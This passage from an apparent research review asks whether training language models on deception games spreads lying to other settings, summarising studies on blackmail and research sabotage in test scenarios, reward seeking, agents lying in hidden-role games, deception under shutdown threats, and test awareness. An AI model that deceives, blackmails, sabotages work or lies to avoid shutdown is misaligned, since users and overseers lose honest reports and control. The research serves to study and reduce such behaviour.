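The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning.

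#### Which lessons spread?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in invented scenarios, for example by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

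The researchers achieved the same improvement by training on conversations in which Claude advised *users* on ethical dilemmas. This took 3 million tokens (pieces of text), compared with 85 million when they trained on scenarios like the test. The model trained on the smaller set also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

A model trained to keep its promises in the fishing game might similarly learn to keep them only in that game. Training on realistic situations may work better. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report that in *Beneficial Trait RL*, researchers at OpenAI rewarded truthfulness and related traits in realistic scenarios, and their models improved on several other alignment tests.

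A model's earlier training can also change what it learns later. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. Training on poker might therefore teach one model that bluffing is part of poker and another that deception is a good way to win.

Developers could try to teach the narrower lesson by telling the model during training that bluffing is allowed in this game. Højmark and colleagues discuss a similar technique called inoculation prompting, which can partly prevent bad behaviour from spreading to other settings but does not always work.

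#### Why varied training matters

How varied the training is may matter as much as which game is used. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model.

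Suppose a model gets 1,000 training updates. If they all come from Stratego, each one can reinforce a habit such as chasing an 8 with a Scout. If they are spread equally over 100 tasks, only ten can reinforce that habit, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a general strategy, such as working out what earns a reward and doing it.

DeepNash trained on only one game, so nothing in its training favored a general strategy of deception. A language model trained on Werewolf among many other tasks is more worrying. Whether it learns to deceive generally probably depends on how many of the other tasks also reward deception. Neither framework has been tested on this question.

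### Does a game give a model permission to lie?

A model that recognises a game may treat lying as part of it, and its score would then be weak evidence of how it behaves at work. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the "magic circle", a game studies term for a space in which players suspend ordinary social rules.

One hidden-role game works the same way under ten themes, including a fantasy quest, hospital triage and insurance claims. Players choose at the start of each mission whether to cooperate or become a secret saboteur, so nobody forces a model to deceive. All 12 models tested were willing to act unethically, hide their intentions and lie.

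Changing the theme lets researchers measure how much the setting matters, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The hospital version still has cards, missions and points, so a model can easily tell that no patients are involved. *The Secret Agenda* has the same limitation. It renamed its teams "Snails" and "Slugs" in one version and "Truthers" and "Liars" in another, and models still lied, but every version was plainly a game.

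*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) tested whether agents lie more when they are given permission to. The agents lived in a simulated world where they could attack each other, and they announced what they would do on the next turn. Without permission to lie, 44% of their announcements were false, compared with 65% when they had explicit permission.

Most of the increase came from agents announcing one target and attacking another, which rose from 17% to 34%. Permission had little effect on how often they declared peace and then attacked. The objection is partly right because permission mattered, but the agents often broke their word without it. Some may have changed their plans after announcing them, and the experiment lacked the most useful comparison, a version that asked the agents to be honest.

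Playing a game is not always enough to make a model lie. In *Lying to Win* (2026), three models played a guessing game under different incentives. None of them deceived without a threat, even when they could win or lose. When the prompt threatened them with shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived in 27% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. *Four Bridges* expects it to make models behave better, so its 73% would be too low, but accepts that a model may worry less about deceiving others if it thinks it is only playing. Since the two effects work in opposite directions, nobody can convert a rate from the game into a rate for ordinary work.

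A ranking might carry over even if the rates do not. Researchers could test this by giving the same eight models a realistic task, asking for an honest report, and giving them an incentive to report falsely. If Grok 4.6 misled its users far more often than GPT-5.6 Terra did, *Four Bridges* would have predicted a difference in honesty outside the game.
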